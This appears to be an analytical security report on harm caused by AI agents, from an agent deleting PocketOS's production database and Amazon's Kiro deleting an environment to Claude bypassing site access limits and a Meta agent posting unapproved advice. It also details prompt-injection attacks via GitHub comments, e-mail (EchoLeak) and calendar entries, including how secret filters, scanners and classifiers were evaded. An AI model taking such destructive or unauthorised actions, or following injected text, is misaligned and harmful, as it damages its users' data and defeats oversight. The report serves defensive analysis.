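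Outside critics focused more on Crane. Boran (2026), in *Vibe coding killed PocketOS's database, not the AI*, quotes a widely shared verdict that the loss was "100% this guy's fault" and finds it harsh but "not entirely wrong". Boran accuses Crane of vibe coding, which means accepting an AI's work without reviewing or even understanding it. Crane's post doesn't establish that, but it does show that the agent could reach a key to production. According to genxjamerican, the deeper fault was a lack of separation of duties, the rule that whoever makes a change should not also approve it.

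Crane accepted part of the blame in a reply quoted by PC Gamer: "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer." In the same reply, Crane compared the vendors' safeguards to car airbags that a customer has paid for but that don't exist. By contrast, another developer, Alexey Grigorev, wrote of having "over-relied on the AI agent" after Claude Code erased a website's live systems, including years of course data. A set-up mistake on a new laptop had caused the deletion, according to Fortune (2026).

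Railway could most easily have prevented the loss, because it could make deletion reversible for every customer with one change, which took four days at most. In hindsight, that makes the missing delay the worst of the four weaknesses. Crane could have kept the key off the computer, but had less reason to do so without knowing what the key could do. PocketOS is still to blame for going three months without a copy of its database elsewhere, when its customers cannot operate without it.

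### Amazon and Meta

Amazon had a comparable dispute over an outage in December 2025. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* cites a Financial Times report in which unnamed employees said that Kiro, Amazon's in-house coding agent, was working autonomously when it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". This caused a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, they said. Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes. This time it had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made wider than expected, according to Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*.

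Amazon publicly rejected the story, attributing the outage to "user error" and a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). The outage affected one tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. The Financial Times had reported at least two outages, but Amazon called the claim of a second "entirely false". Amazon also introduced mandatory peer review for access to production.

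The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment. It argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The permissions did allow that, but a human engineer with the same role might not have chosen to delete a working environment. Peer review is a sensible remedy under either account.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gives first-hand evidence that agents sometimes work around an obstacle when they should stop. It reports that Claude submitted forms on real websites and got past access restrictions, though the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact. Anthropic responded by ending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal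 Tests*.

An agent can also cause harm by giving bad advice to someone with more access. In March 2026 an engineer at Meta posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague asked an AI agent to analyse it. The agent posted an answer without permission. An employee who acted on that answer exposed large amounts of company data, for more than two hours, to engineers who weren't authorised to see it. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, which retells a report by The Information, adds that Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. Meta confirmed that an incident took place but said that "no user data was mishandled".

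Amazon described a similar chain of events that same month, in a second rebuttal of the Financial Times, which had linked outages on Amazon's shopping site to AI-written code. Amazon said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Nobody had planted the text, but the tool presented it as current.

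Taking credentials away from the agent would not have prevented the harm in either case, because the person who acted already had the access. A second reviewer might have prevented it if they had checked the advice against something other than the same agent. Meta could also have required a person to approve the agent's answer before it appeared on the forum, but a colleague who trusted the agent might have approved it anyway.

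### How Cyera arrived at 188 cases

The security company Cyera has tried to count such incidents. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) started with 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, taken from incident databases, research, the security press and online discussions. They cleaned the records, filtered them for relevance and grouped them with a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7, and the research team then reviewed the results by hand. That left 344 cases relevant to companies, including 188 in which an AI system did direct harm without an outside attacker.

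The definition of the 188 cases changes within the study. Halamish and Tokarev later describe them as cases that involved corporate production environments. *I Asked an AI Agent to Help*, a post by MrsBotatoPotato, written as a member of the team, also describes them as the ones that "hit production". This differs from the earlier definition, because an agent can do harm outside production and an attacker can strike inside it. The published categories don't resolve the inconsistency. They list 59 cases of weak access control or bypassed safeguards, 22 of exposed data and 137 of real-world damage, which add up to 218 rather than 188. Perhaps 30 cases fall into two categories, but the study doesn't explain the difference.

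Some of the examples are also a poor fit for a study of companies and their agents. One is a user's complaint that Claude Code moved money between two of the user's own cryptocurrency wallets. Another is a Sears customer-service system whose records were in a publicly accessible database, which is a storage mistake rather than something an agent did. The study also lists three incidents in which an agent stuck in a loop ran up a $47,000 bill. The identical sums suggest that these are one incident reported three times, though they may be separate.

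Cyera's study still described some of PocketOS's data as permanently lost a month after Railway had restored it, an error that a manual review should have caught. Cyera drew on trackers run by the OECD, and OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) has a machine-written summary that also records "significant data loss". The study cites The Guardian for its account, so the mistake may not have come from the OECD. Either way, a model that sorts second-hand summaries cannot detect when they are out of date.

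Cyera benefits from a high count because it sells Agent Guardian, a product for controlling agents, which it promoted with a blog series that includes *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026). Halamish and Tokarev argue that the true number is much higher because companies rarely publicise accidents they can quietly repair. That is plausible, so 188 could be too low even if some of the cases don't belong in the count.

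The study found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, followed by a steep rise from December. More companies were using coding agents by then, and stories about their accidents had become popular, so the rise doesn't show that any given agent became more dangerous. Incident databases don't record how many tasks agents finished without damage, so the risk per task can't be calculated from them. The most useful figure is probably the 65 cases in which an agent deleted or wiped something. Even if many of these were duplicates or unconfirmed complaints, PocketOS's accident would still be far from unique.

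## How GitHub comments made three coding agents leak keys

PocketOS lost its database without any attacker. On a public code repository, though, a stranger can often start a company's coding agent and write much of what it reads. In April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan published *Comment And Control* (Guan, 2026), a demonstration developed with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. In it, text typed into GitHub led agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub to publish the keys they held. The title is a pun on "command and control", the usual term for the servers through which attackers direct hijacked machines. This attack needs no such server because both the instructions and the stolen keys pass through GitHub.

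### Agents that strangers can start

Companies put coding agents in build pipelines for chores such as reviewing pull requests, sorting bug reports and fixing failing tests. Many companies publish some of their code and accept contributions to it, so much of this work comes from outsiders. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) counted roughly 30,300 workflow files on GitHub in September 2026 that refer to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 that refer to OpenAI's equivalent and 1,600 that refer to Google's. These are counts of files, not companies, and they don't show how many of the agents a stranger could start.

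A workflow file lists the events that start a job, such as a new pull request, a new issue (a bug report or request) or a comment. When one occurs, GitHub starts a temporary machine, and the workflow gives the agent a prompt, tools and credentials. This happens without any action by the company's staff, whereas in the more familiar kind of prompt injection, an attacker plants text on a web page and has to wait for someone to ask an agent to read it.

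The agent may read the titles and descriptions of issues and pull requests, the comments below them, and the proposed code. Some workflows paste a title into the prompt, while others have the agent fetch the text with a tool. Having the agent fetch the text isn't much safer. Rein Daelman of the security company Aikido, quoted by CyberScoop, warned that Claude could leak a privileged GitHub token even when it had fetched the outsider's text itself.

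Contributors can also supply an agent's standing instructions, even when the agent is reviewing their work. Coding agents read these instructions from a file in the repository, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. A workflow that downloads a contributor's proposed version of the code also downloads the contributor's version of this file. Isbarov and colleagues found that agents loaded the file as guidance from the project, with more authority than a pull request's description. They also write that the leading models increasingly resist instructions in descriptions.

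This applies mainly to public repositories, because strangers cannot open issues in private ones. However, an employee may still paste a customer's words into an issue in a private repository.

### What each agent read and leaked

The three agents do different jobs, and the attacker's text reached them by different routes.

| | Claude Code Security Review | Gemini CLI Action | GitHub Copilot Agent |
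|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Checks pull requests for security flaws | Responds to issues | Writes a pull request to resolve an issue |
| What the attacker wrote | The title of a pull request | The title of an issue and comments below it | An issue containing hidden text |
| What started the agent | The pull request | Activity on the issue | A user who assigned the issue to it |
| What leaked | An Anthropic API key and a GitHub token | A Gemini API key | Four credentials, including GitHub tokens |
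| Where it appeared | In the agent's review comment and the job's log | In a public comment on the issue | In a file within the agent's pull request |

An API key lets its holder use a service on the owner's account, and anyone with a GitHub token can act on the repository within the job's permissions.

In the Claude case, the workflow placed the title in the prompt without separating it from the instructions, and the model treated part of the title as a request to run commands. The harness ran them with access to all the job's credentials. The output was added to the model's context, the model included it in its security findings, and the harness published those findings as a review. Each step resembled the agent's normal work, because a security reviewer has to examine the system and report what it finds.

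Google's agent had safety instructions in its prompt. The attacker's comments imitated a trusted section of that prompt, and the model followed them instead of the safety instructions.

GitHub's agent was harder to exploit because GitHub had added three protections that don't depend on the model's judgement: a filter that removed secrets from the environment of shell commands, a scanner that looked for keys before the agent uploaded its work, and a firewall. Guan got past all three. The filter covered the shell but not other programs on the same machine, including an MCP server that still held the credentials. The scanner didn't recognise the keys in the agent's file. The firewall let the file through because it has to allow traffic to GitHub, where the agent delivers its work.

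GitHub's filter applied Goel's remedy by removing secrets from one process, but left them in neighbouring processes. Anthropic made a similar mistake. Microsoft's threat-intelligence team (Microsoft, 2026) reports that the Claude Code Action could remove secrets from the environment of shell commands, but its file-reading tool ran outside that protection and could still access them. Microsoft told Anthropic about the flaw on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic blocked this access on 5 May.

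The Copilot attack did require a person to assign the issue to the agent. That person saw a harmless request, because Guan had put the instructions in a kind of hidden note that GitHub's page doesn't display. A human check protects much less when the person and the model see different text. GitHub's rule that the agent doesn't receive comments from people without write access doesn't help when the instructions are in the issue itself.

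### When GitHub withholds secrets, and when it does not

By default, when someone proposes a change from a fork (their own copy of the repository), GitHub withholds the repository's secrets from the job that the pull request starts. Guan acknowledges that this protects many projects from the pull-request version of the attack.

An agent normally needs at least one secret, the key for its language model. A company that wants automatic reviews of strangers' pull requests therefore has a strong reason to lift the protection, which it can do by switching to the `pull_request_target` trigger, which makes secrets available to the job. Isbarov and colleagues had to make this change to Google's workflow before they could test attacks from forks on it, so their results for that workflow apply only to companies that have also changed the default.

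The protection also covers only pull requests. A stranger who opens an issue submits no code, so GitHub runs the company's own workflow with whatever secrets the company has assigned to it. Google's agent leaked its key in this kind of workflow.

A company can also switch off the write-access check that Claude Code and Codex apply by default. Anthropic warns in its documentation that the setting for this is risky. But RyotaK (2026) reported in *Poisoning Claude Code* that Anthropic's own example workflow for sorting issues used the setting, and many projects inherited the weakness from that example. RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, also found that in one mode Claude Code's check accepted any automated account regardless of its permissions, which exposed even workflows that had left the check on. Anthropic fixed that flaw in January 2026, four days after receiving the report.

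A company can instead require an employee to approve each run that an outsider's contribution would trigger. Isbarov and colleagues point out that refusing approval prevents every attack they studied, because the agent never runs, but granting it leaves the agent fully exposed to them. The protection therefore depends on how carefully the employee reads the contribution, including any instruction files and hidden text.

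### What the vendors paid and what they fixed

Guan reported the Claude flaw to Anthropic in October 2025. *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked whether the technique could also steal tokens and keys, and Guan demonstrated that it could. In November, Anthropic paid $100 and raised the flaw's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10. It also blocked one command Guan had used and added a warning to the documentation that the action is "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted pull requests.

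Blocking one command was a weak fix because, as Guan notes, the agent could get the same information in other ways. Guan recommends listing the few tools an agent may use instead of the ones it may not. The warning is more useful, but following it means not using the product to review untrusted contributions, which most need a security review and which companies would obviously want it to check.

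Google accepted the Gemini report and paid $1,337. GitHub first closed the Copilot report, calling the problem a known issue that it could not reproduce. Guan replied with evidence from Copilot's code that GitHub had designed it to prevent such leaks. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500 in March 2026, but still described the exposure as an architectural limitation that it was exploring ways to restrict.

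The size of a bounty is a poor measure of how dangerous a flaw is. Anthropic paid $100 for a flaw it scored at 9.4, and later paid RyotaK a total of $4,800 for a set of flaws it scored at 7.8.

*GitInject* tests these products more broadly. Isbarov and colleagues created temporary GitHub repositories and ran eleven attack scenarios against five real workflows, using agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, as well as the open-source coding agent Cline. At least one severe attack worked against every vendor in the configurations they tested. They ran each scenario five times, and on GitHub all five runs gave the same outcome.

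That consistency suggests that these attacks depended more on how the workflow handled files and credentials than on occasional model errors. A comparison with simulated tests also supports this. Of the 69 possible attack routes that Isbarov and colleagues compared, 14 worked on GitHub. AgentDojo, a widely used simulator for testing agents, missed ten of those 14, mostly because it didn't reproduce the files and credentials present on a real build machine. It also predicted success for eight routes that GitHub's restrictions blocked. Companies shouldn't expect 14 in 69 attacks to work, because the researchers deliberately included routes they knew the infrastructure would block. But a company that tests its agent only in a simulator could easily fix the wrong problems.

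### The dispute over advisories

When Guan published, none of the three vendors had issued a public advisory or obtained a CVE, an entry in the international catalogue of software flaws. Guan told Lyons that some users were certainly still on vulnerable versions and might never find out. Many companies "pin" the components of their pipelines, staying on a chosen version until someone decides to change it. Security guides recommend pinning as protection against tampered updates, so the companies still running vulnerable versions may well include careful ones.

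None of the vendors answered Lyons' questions, but their replies to Guan suggest a defence. Anthropic said it hadn't designed the action to withstand prompt injection, and GitHub called its problem an architectural limitation. An advisory typically names the affected versions and the version that fixes them, but there is no fixed version to name if the weakness is that a model may follow instructions in text it reads.

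This argument is less convincing because Anthropic had rated the flaw critical, changed the product and rewritten the documentation, and users on older versions needed to know that. An advisory can also recommend a change of settings, which was the more important remedy here. Guan's position is stronger, at least in Anthropic's case.

Other flaws in the same products did get public notices:

- **Gemini CLI.** Google published an advisory on 24 April 2026, nine days after Guan's disclosure, for a separate flaw in how the agent decided which repositories and tools to trust. The entry in a public database, OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), gives it the maximum severity of 10.0. The CVE followed two months later, on 24 June. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), the record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists fixes in version 0.39.1 of Gemini CLI and version 0.1.22 of its GitHub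 action.
- **Claude Code.** A CVE of 23 June 2026 covers a website that Claude Code had approved in advance, so that a hijacked agent could send data to an attacker's pages there without asking anyone. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) rates it medium and lists version 2.1.163 as the fix.

Researchers from the security company Novee presented flaws matching both descriptions at the Black Hat conference in August 2026, along with flaws in OpenAI's Codex, according to SC Media. Both entries cover a specific mistake in the software around the model, and each mistake has a version that fixes it. The catalogue seems to work reasonably well for such mistakes, but it works badly when settings that each behave as documented are unsafe together. Most of the exposure in pipelines comes from these combinations.

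### Exposed workflows at large companies

Guan's results were demonstrations, and the Claude one used a repository set up for the purpose. Earlier, in December 2025, Aikido's *PromptPwnd*, by Daelman, reported that at least five Fortune 500 companies had workflows with the same weakness. The workflows involved Gemini CLI, Claude Code, Codex and GitHub's AI Inference. Google's public repository for Gemini CLI was also vulnerable, and Google fixed it within four days.

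*AI Agents Create Critical Supply Chain Risk in GitHub Actions* (Underhill, 2025) reports that Aikido called this the first confirmed "real-world demonstration" that prompt injection could compromise build pipelines. Aikido found that an attacker could have exploited real workflows, not that one had. It withheld some evidence while working with affected companies, so its count of five rests largely on its word. That count is a minimum, and the number of companies examined is unknown, so it can't show how common the problem was. It does establish that large companies with their own security departments had made this mistake.

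Microsoft has since seen unknown people try such attacks in public repositories. In one case, an agent that handled issues could read files and propose changes. Someone filed what looked like an ordinary feature request, and the agent prepared a change to a documentation page that would have stolen visitors' login sessions. The repository was a copy of a well-known project, and Microsoft believes the attacker was using the copy to test what worked. The change could have harmed visitors only if a person or an automatic process had merged it.

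### The Cline compromise

Less than three weeks after Aikido's announcement, Cline, which had reported 5 million installations of its coding tool, added an agent with the same weakness to its pipeline. From 21 December 2025, a workflow ran Claude to write a first response to every new issue. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the workflow by opening an issue, and Claude could run shell commands.

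The workflow could read the code and edit issues but could not change the code, so a reviewer checking its permissions might have approved it. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account, describes a risk that those permissions did not show. The job shared a cache, a store of files that GitHub keeps for reuse, with another job that published test versions of Cline every night. Anyone who controlled the first job could plant files that the second would run, and the second held the credentials for publishing. This is a form of what Goel calls privilege amplification, with the cache taking the place of a submitted change. The credentials for test versions could also publish ordinary releases, so the separation between the two was weaker than it looked.

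Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness to Cline on 1 January 2026. After three more attempts to reach the company, Khan published *Clinejection* on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. But it deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which developers install JavaScript packages, and left the exposed one active. The management page that staff checked showed no active tokens.

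An anonymous sender then claimed to Khan to have working Cline credentials, and Khan forwarded the message to Cline. Cline replied on 11 February that it had revoked all its credentials. Six days later, someone used the token that had not been revoked to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool.

The altered package installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, on the user's machine without permission. It was the current version for about eight hours. The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in that time, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Rizwan reports that the rest of the package was unchanged and that nobody took user data. Cline's editor extensions were not affected. Cline was lucky, because the intruder could have used the same token to publish a program that stole developers'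 keys.

The unauthorised release was therefore a real attack on a published package. The issue-handling agent was very probably the way in, though the public evidence is circumstantial. Khan found suspicious failures in the nightly publishing jobs between 31 January and 3 February, with traces of a cache-tampering tool that Khan had released earlier for research. Khan could not establish how the intruder got in but considered the issue agent the most obvious route. Cline's post-mortem treats it as the cause. The newsletter post *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* attributes the attack to a bug hunter who had noticed Khan's public test before the disclosure. The Hacker News (2026) described the attacker's identity and aims as unclear.

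Cline published an advisory two days after the release. The three larger vendors had published none for Guan's findings, but Cline had a specific altered version of its package to warn about, and thousands of people had downloaded it.

Rizwan now says that giving a model a shell while it reads untrusted text in a pipeline is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". Cline has abandoned its issue agent and says any successor will be read-only and have no shell. It has also stopped using the cache in publishing jobs and replaced its permanent npm token with proof of identity that GitHub issues for each run. Cline still needed the cache change because an intruder who reached a publishing job through the cache could misuse the job's access while it ran, even with no permanent token to steal. GitHub Agentic Workflows, a design covered later, keeps secrets away from the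 agent.

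## What changes when an office assistant can also run code

The GitHub attacks worked on agents that could run commands or change code. An office assistant often can't do either, but it also reads text from strangers, mostly in e-mail and calendar invitations. Two findings allow a rough comparison between assistants that can't run commands and those that can. In EchoLeak, an e-mail could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office staff, leak internal data. In the second, a calendar entry led Anthropic's Claude Desktop to run a stranger's code on the user's computer.

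### How an e-mail could leak data through Microsoft 365 Copilot

When an employee asks Microsoft 365 Copilot a question, it searches the employee's mailbox, files, internal sites and Teams chats, and adds to the model's context whatever looks relevant. Only employees can ask it questions, but the search also covered e-mail from outside the company, which anyone can send. Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, found that such an e-mail was enough to steal data, as Ravia (2025) describes in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*.

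The attacker sent the employee an e-mail containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question that seemed related to the e-mail, the search added the e-mail to the model's context alongside confidential material. The model followed the instructions and put the most sensitive detail it could find into the web address of an image in its answer. Browsers load images automatically, so the employee's browser sent the data to the attacker's server when it requested the image. Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee only had to use Copilot as usual.

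The attack could expose anything in the model's context, including the whole conversation and every document Copilot had fetched for it. That is less than everything the employee could open, and it depended partly on what the employee asked. Ravia calls the underlying fault an "LLM scope violation", a new name for a confused deputy problem in which untrusted text makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent.

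Microsoft had four safeguards in place, and the attack got past all of them.

| Safeguard | Purpose | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier for injected instructions | Keep malicious text away from the model | The e-mail read like an ordinary request to an employee |
| A link filter | Remove outside links and images from answers | It missed some ways of writing them |
| A browser policy | Load images only from approved sites | An approved Microsoft service would itself contact outside addresses |
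| Source references | Show the employee which material an answer used | The model left the e-mail out when the e-mail asked it to |

The link filter and the browser policy are ordinary code, and Microsoft could find and close the gaps in them. The classifier's task is harder because, as with Goel's content filter, an attack can be worded much like a legitimate request.

In *EchoLeak*, a case study based on published material, Reddy and Gujral (2025) expect that strict limits on where the browser may send requests would have prevented the data leak, but that labels marking outside text as untrusted would not have been enough. One passage refers to "our tests", but the limitations section makes clear that they ran none. Their reasoning is still sound, because the attack still had to send the data out, whatever the model had read.

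### How Microsoft fixed it

Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. According to Reddy and Gujral's timeline, Microsoft made partial repairs in April, completed the fix on its own servers in May, and published an advisory on 11 June. The advisory, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, states that it was published for transparency, that customers need to do nothing, and that nobody had exploited the flaw.

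One change on Microsoft's servers protected every customer, including those who never read advisories. Companies that had pinned vulnerable pipeline components got no such automatic fix. But Microsoft's customers could do little to protect themselves in the months before the change, and Ravia knew of no setting that would have prevented the attack.

SOC Prime's *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability* describes controls that keep outside e-mail, or e-mail with a sensitivity label, away from Copilot. These controls make Copilot somewhat less useful, and a sales team whose assistant cannot read customers' e-mail will probably want the block on outside e-mail switched off again.

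Willison (2025) recognised the lethal trifecta in EchoLeak and counted about a dozen products that had already had a similar weakness, including Copilot itself. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an e-mail attack on Copilot, discovered in February 2024, that required the employee to click a link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, about six months before Aim Labs reported a version that needed no click. Another disclosure flaw in Copilot followed in October 2025, and STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists it with the same severity score that Microsoft had given EchoLeak.

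ShadowLeak, a related attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, used an email to make the agent search a connected Gmail account and send out what it found. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the request was sent from the service's servers. A company monitoring its employees' browsers and laptops might therefore have seen nothing. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there is no evidence of victims.

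### From a calendar entry to a command

Claude Desktop is Anthropic's application for personal computers. Its users can add desktop extensions, which are MCP servers that install with one click and run on the user's machine. Unlike browser extensions, they run outside any sandbox. An extension can therefore read files, run commands, use stored credentials and change the computer's settings, according to *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, published on 9 February 2026 by LayerX, a browser-security company that Akamai has since bought.

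Paz, the LayerX researcher who reported the problem, tested Claude with a Google Calendar connector and Desktop Commander, an extension that runs commands. Paz asked Claude to check the latest calendar events and then "take care of it". One event contained plainly worded instructions to download some code and run it, and Claude did so through Desktop Commander without asking first. The calendar connector returned an event and Desktop Commander ran a command, as each was designed to do.

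Paz argues that a human assistant would have taken the request to mean sorting out the schedule. That seems right, but the request was unusually open because it told Claude to act on whatever the calendar contained. Copilot's user, by contrast, could have asked about almost any topic the e-mail seemed to cover. Paz calls the attack reliable but gives no success rate, and doesn't report whether a narrower request, such as listing the day's meetings, would have had the same result.

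LayerX estimated the attack's reach at more than 10,000 active users and 50 extensions. But a user was exposed only if they had a source that outsiders could write to and a tool that could run commands without approval. LayerX doesn't estimate how many of the 10,000 users met these conditions, and it could be a small share.

The severity score needs similar care. LayerX's post says that the flaw "earned" the maximum of 10, but Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* reports that Paz assigned the score, using the standard CVSS scales. Even official bodies can score the same flaw differently. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Paz's score of 10 shows how bad a successful attack would be, which is hard to dispute, but it is not a reliable measure of how many users could be affected.

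### What an attacker gains from a command

EchoLeak and the calendar attack differ in more than whether the assistant could run commands. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, while Claude Desktop runs on the user's computer, and the users also made different requests. A flaw that Oasis Security reported in July 2026 allows a better comparison, because the same entry point led to different results on different installations of Claude Desktop.

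A user who clicked a crafted link gave Claude an attacker's instructions, which ran before the user could review them. Oasis Security's *Promptfiction Claude Desktop Technical Report* says the attack worked even on a default installation with no connectors, where Claude could find a sensitive earlier conversation and upload it to the attacker's storage. On computers with certain local extensions, the same link could lead to code execution. Anthropic patched the flaw, according to Expert Insights' *Claude Desktop Flaw Let A Single Link Steal Data And Run Code* (2026).

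An attacker who can run a command gets all the ambient authority of the user's account, whereas the default installation gave the attacker only a conversation. Anthropic's *Deploying enterprise-grade MCP servers with desktop extensions* recommends extensions to companies partly because they use the employee's existing logins and browser sessions and can connect to private databases and internal systems without extra set-up. A hostile program started through an extension could look for the same logins.

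The attacker also stops depending on the model once their code is running. In EchoLeak, each theft required an employee to ask a suitable question and the model to follow the instructions in the attacker's e-mail again. A program already running on a laptop needs neither. It can keep running after the user closes Claude, and filters on the model's input and output don't apply to it.

Recovery is also harder. Microsoft closed the EchoLeak path for everyone by changing its servers, but a company that finds an attacker's program on a developer's laptop has to replace every credential the program could have read and check what the attacker did with them before they were replaced. Cline's experience shows how easily a company can miss a credential.

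A data leak can still be more serious than a compromised computer, since the contents of a chief executive's mailbox may be worth more than control of a trainee's laptop. But an office assistant that can run commands exposes both its user's mailbox and laptop to anyone who can send that user an invitation.

### Seven approvals and twelve paths

Companies usually approve connectors one at a time. Anthropic's course for administrators tells them to ask which groups need each connector and whether those groups need to change data or only read it. The course calls read access lower-risk and suggests a separate sign-off for write access. This is sensible advice for a single connector, but in Paz's test the stranger's text came in through the calendar connector, which only needed to read data and which a reviewer following the course would have classed as lower-risk.

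To see what such a review misses, suppose that an assistant can read four sources: e-mail, the calendar, support tickets and the company's internal wiki. It also has three tools that act, which can run commands, send e-mail and change tickets. The company has made seven approvals. But text from any source can influence the use of any tool, so the number of source-to-action pairs is

4 × 3 = 12.

Outsiders can write to the first three sources by sending e-mails and invitations or, if they are customers, by filing tickets. Only employees can edit the wiki. So 3 × 3 = 9 pairs begin with text an outsider may have written, and three of those end in a command.

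A company can reduce these numbers by removing a connector or by separating sessions, so that no conversation has all the sources and tools. The table compares some options.

| Set-up | All pairs | Pairs that start with outsiders' text | Of those, pairs that end in a command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one session | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Remove the command tool | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Remove the calendar | 9 | 6 | 2 |
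| Split A: e-mail and calendar with sending e-mail; tickets and wiki with commands and changing tickets | 2 + 4 = 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Split B: e-mail, calendar and tickets with sending e-mail and changing tickets; wiki with commands | 6 + 1 = 7 | 6 | 0 |

Removing the calendar would have stopped Paz's attack, but an e-mail or a ticket could still lead to a command. Removing the command tool blocks all three paths. Split A has fewer pairs, but Split B is safer for the laptop because no outsider's text shares a session with the command tool. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of risk, and a reviewer should look at which pairs remain. However, under Split B, reading a customer's ticket and fixing the code takes two sessions.

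The number of pairs to review grows quickly, because each new tool adds one pair for every source. With ten sources and ten tools, a company has made 20 approvals but created 100 pairs, and probably nobody has considered most of them.

The count also leaves out some paths. If the office session in split B could edit the wiki, a hostile e-mail might lead the assistant to copy instructions there, and the session with the command tool could read them later. A command tool with the user's full privileges can also open files and use logins that belong to the other session, so the protection from the split depends on how well that tool is restricted, for example by a sandbox.

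Multiplying sources by tools would also have missed the EchoLeak attack on Copilot, because the result would have been zero. Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot could not send e-mail on its own, and the attack used no acting tool. The data left because the browser displayed an image, so a careful reviewer would also have to count displaying an answer as an action.

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude's users can switch connectors on or off for each conversation, which lets them roughly control which apps are combined. The documentation also says that Claude can use a connected app when it seems useful, without the user naming it. This is convenient, but users have to decide which apps to allow together before starting, when they may not know which ones the task will involve.

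### Did users accept the combined risk?

Anthropic declined to fix the calendar problem, telling LayerX that it "falls outside our current threat model". In CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026), company spokesperson Jennifer Martinez explained why. She said a victim must have installed both tools on purpose and allowed them to run without prompts. Users choose their MCP servers and the servers' permissions, so in the company's view those choices and the computer's existing controls set the security boundary, and users should be as careful with these servers as with other third-party software. Martinez added that prompt injection affects all language models and that the whole industry is working on it.

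The best part of this reply is the point about prompts, because a user who had kept them on would have had a chance to stop the command. LayerX stresses that no confirmation appeared, but its post doesn't mention that the user could have required one. Roy Ben Alta, head of the AI company Oakie.ai, also defended Anthropic, telling CSO Online that chaining actions together is what agents are for. Ben Alta would leave the fix to companies, which can control the extensions they deploy. Geordie AI's *Technical Advisory Claude Desktop Extensions Tool Chaining Vulnerability* takes a middle position, arguing that the extensions make dangerous combinations easier to create but don't introduce a fundamentally new vulnerability.

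Users who chose both connectors did so on separate screens. Anthropic's launch post, *Desktop Extensions*, describes an installation window with information about one extension, the permissions and settings it needs, and an "Install" button. Someone might add Desktop Commander in March to tidy up files and a calendar connector in June to keep track of meetings. Neither window, as described, would warn them that a stranger's invitation could now lead to a command running on their computer. Letting a tool run without asking for approval is also weaker consent than it sounds, because the user is probably thinking only of their own requests.

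Anthropic's description of the feature as a "local development tool" fits badly with how it promoted extensions. In the launch post, Anthropic wrote that local MCP servers had been largely out of reach for non-technical users, and presented extensions as the solution. Anthropic's *Getting Started with Local MCP Servers on Claude Desktop* (2026), a help page dated five weeks after LayerX's report, still told readers they could install these servers "as easily as browser extensions". A browser extension runs inside the browser's sandbox, so an accountant who relies on this comparison will badly underestimate what a desktop extension can do.

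Rock Lambros, who runs the security firm RockCyber, raised another good objection when he told CSO Online that Anthropic had already built a sandbox for Claude Code, so it knew how to contain an agent that runs commands. Paz also said that Copilot, OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet ask for permission before going beyond the user's explicit request. That comparison comes from Paz's own tests, and LayerX had security products to sell, but Anthropic confirmed much of the report.

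Anthropic has fixed flaws in individual extensions. In July 2025, Koi Security reported that Anthropic's own Chrome, iMessage and Apple Notes extensions were vulnerable to injected commands, and Anthropic rated the severity 8.9, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Claude Desktop Extensions Vulnerable to Web-Based Prompt Injection*. Techlomedia's *Critical flaw discovered in Claude Desktop Extensions patched by Anthropic* (2025) reports that the extensions had failed to check their input properly and that Anthropic patched all three. Those were coding mistakes that were easy to locate, but the calendar attack doesn't depend on a faulty line of code, and Paz expects that a fix would take weeks of redesign.

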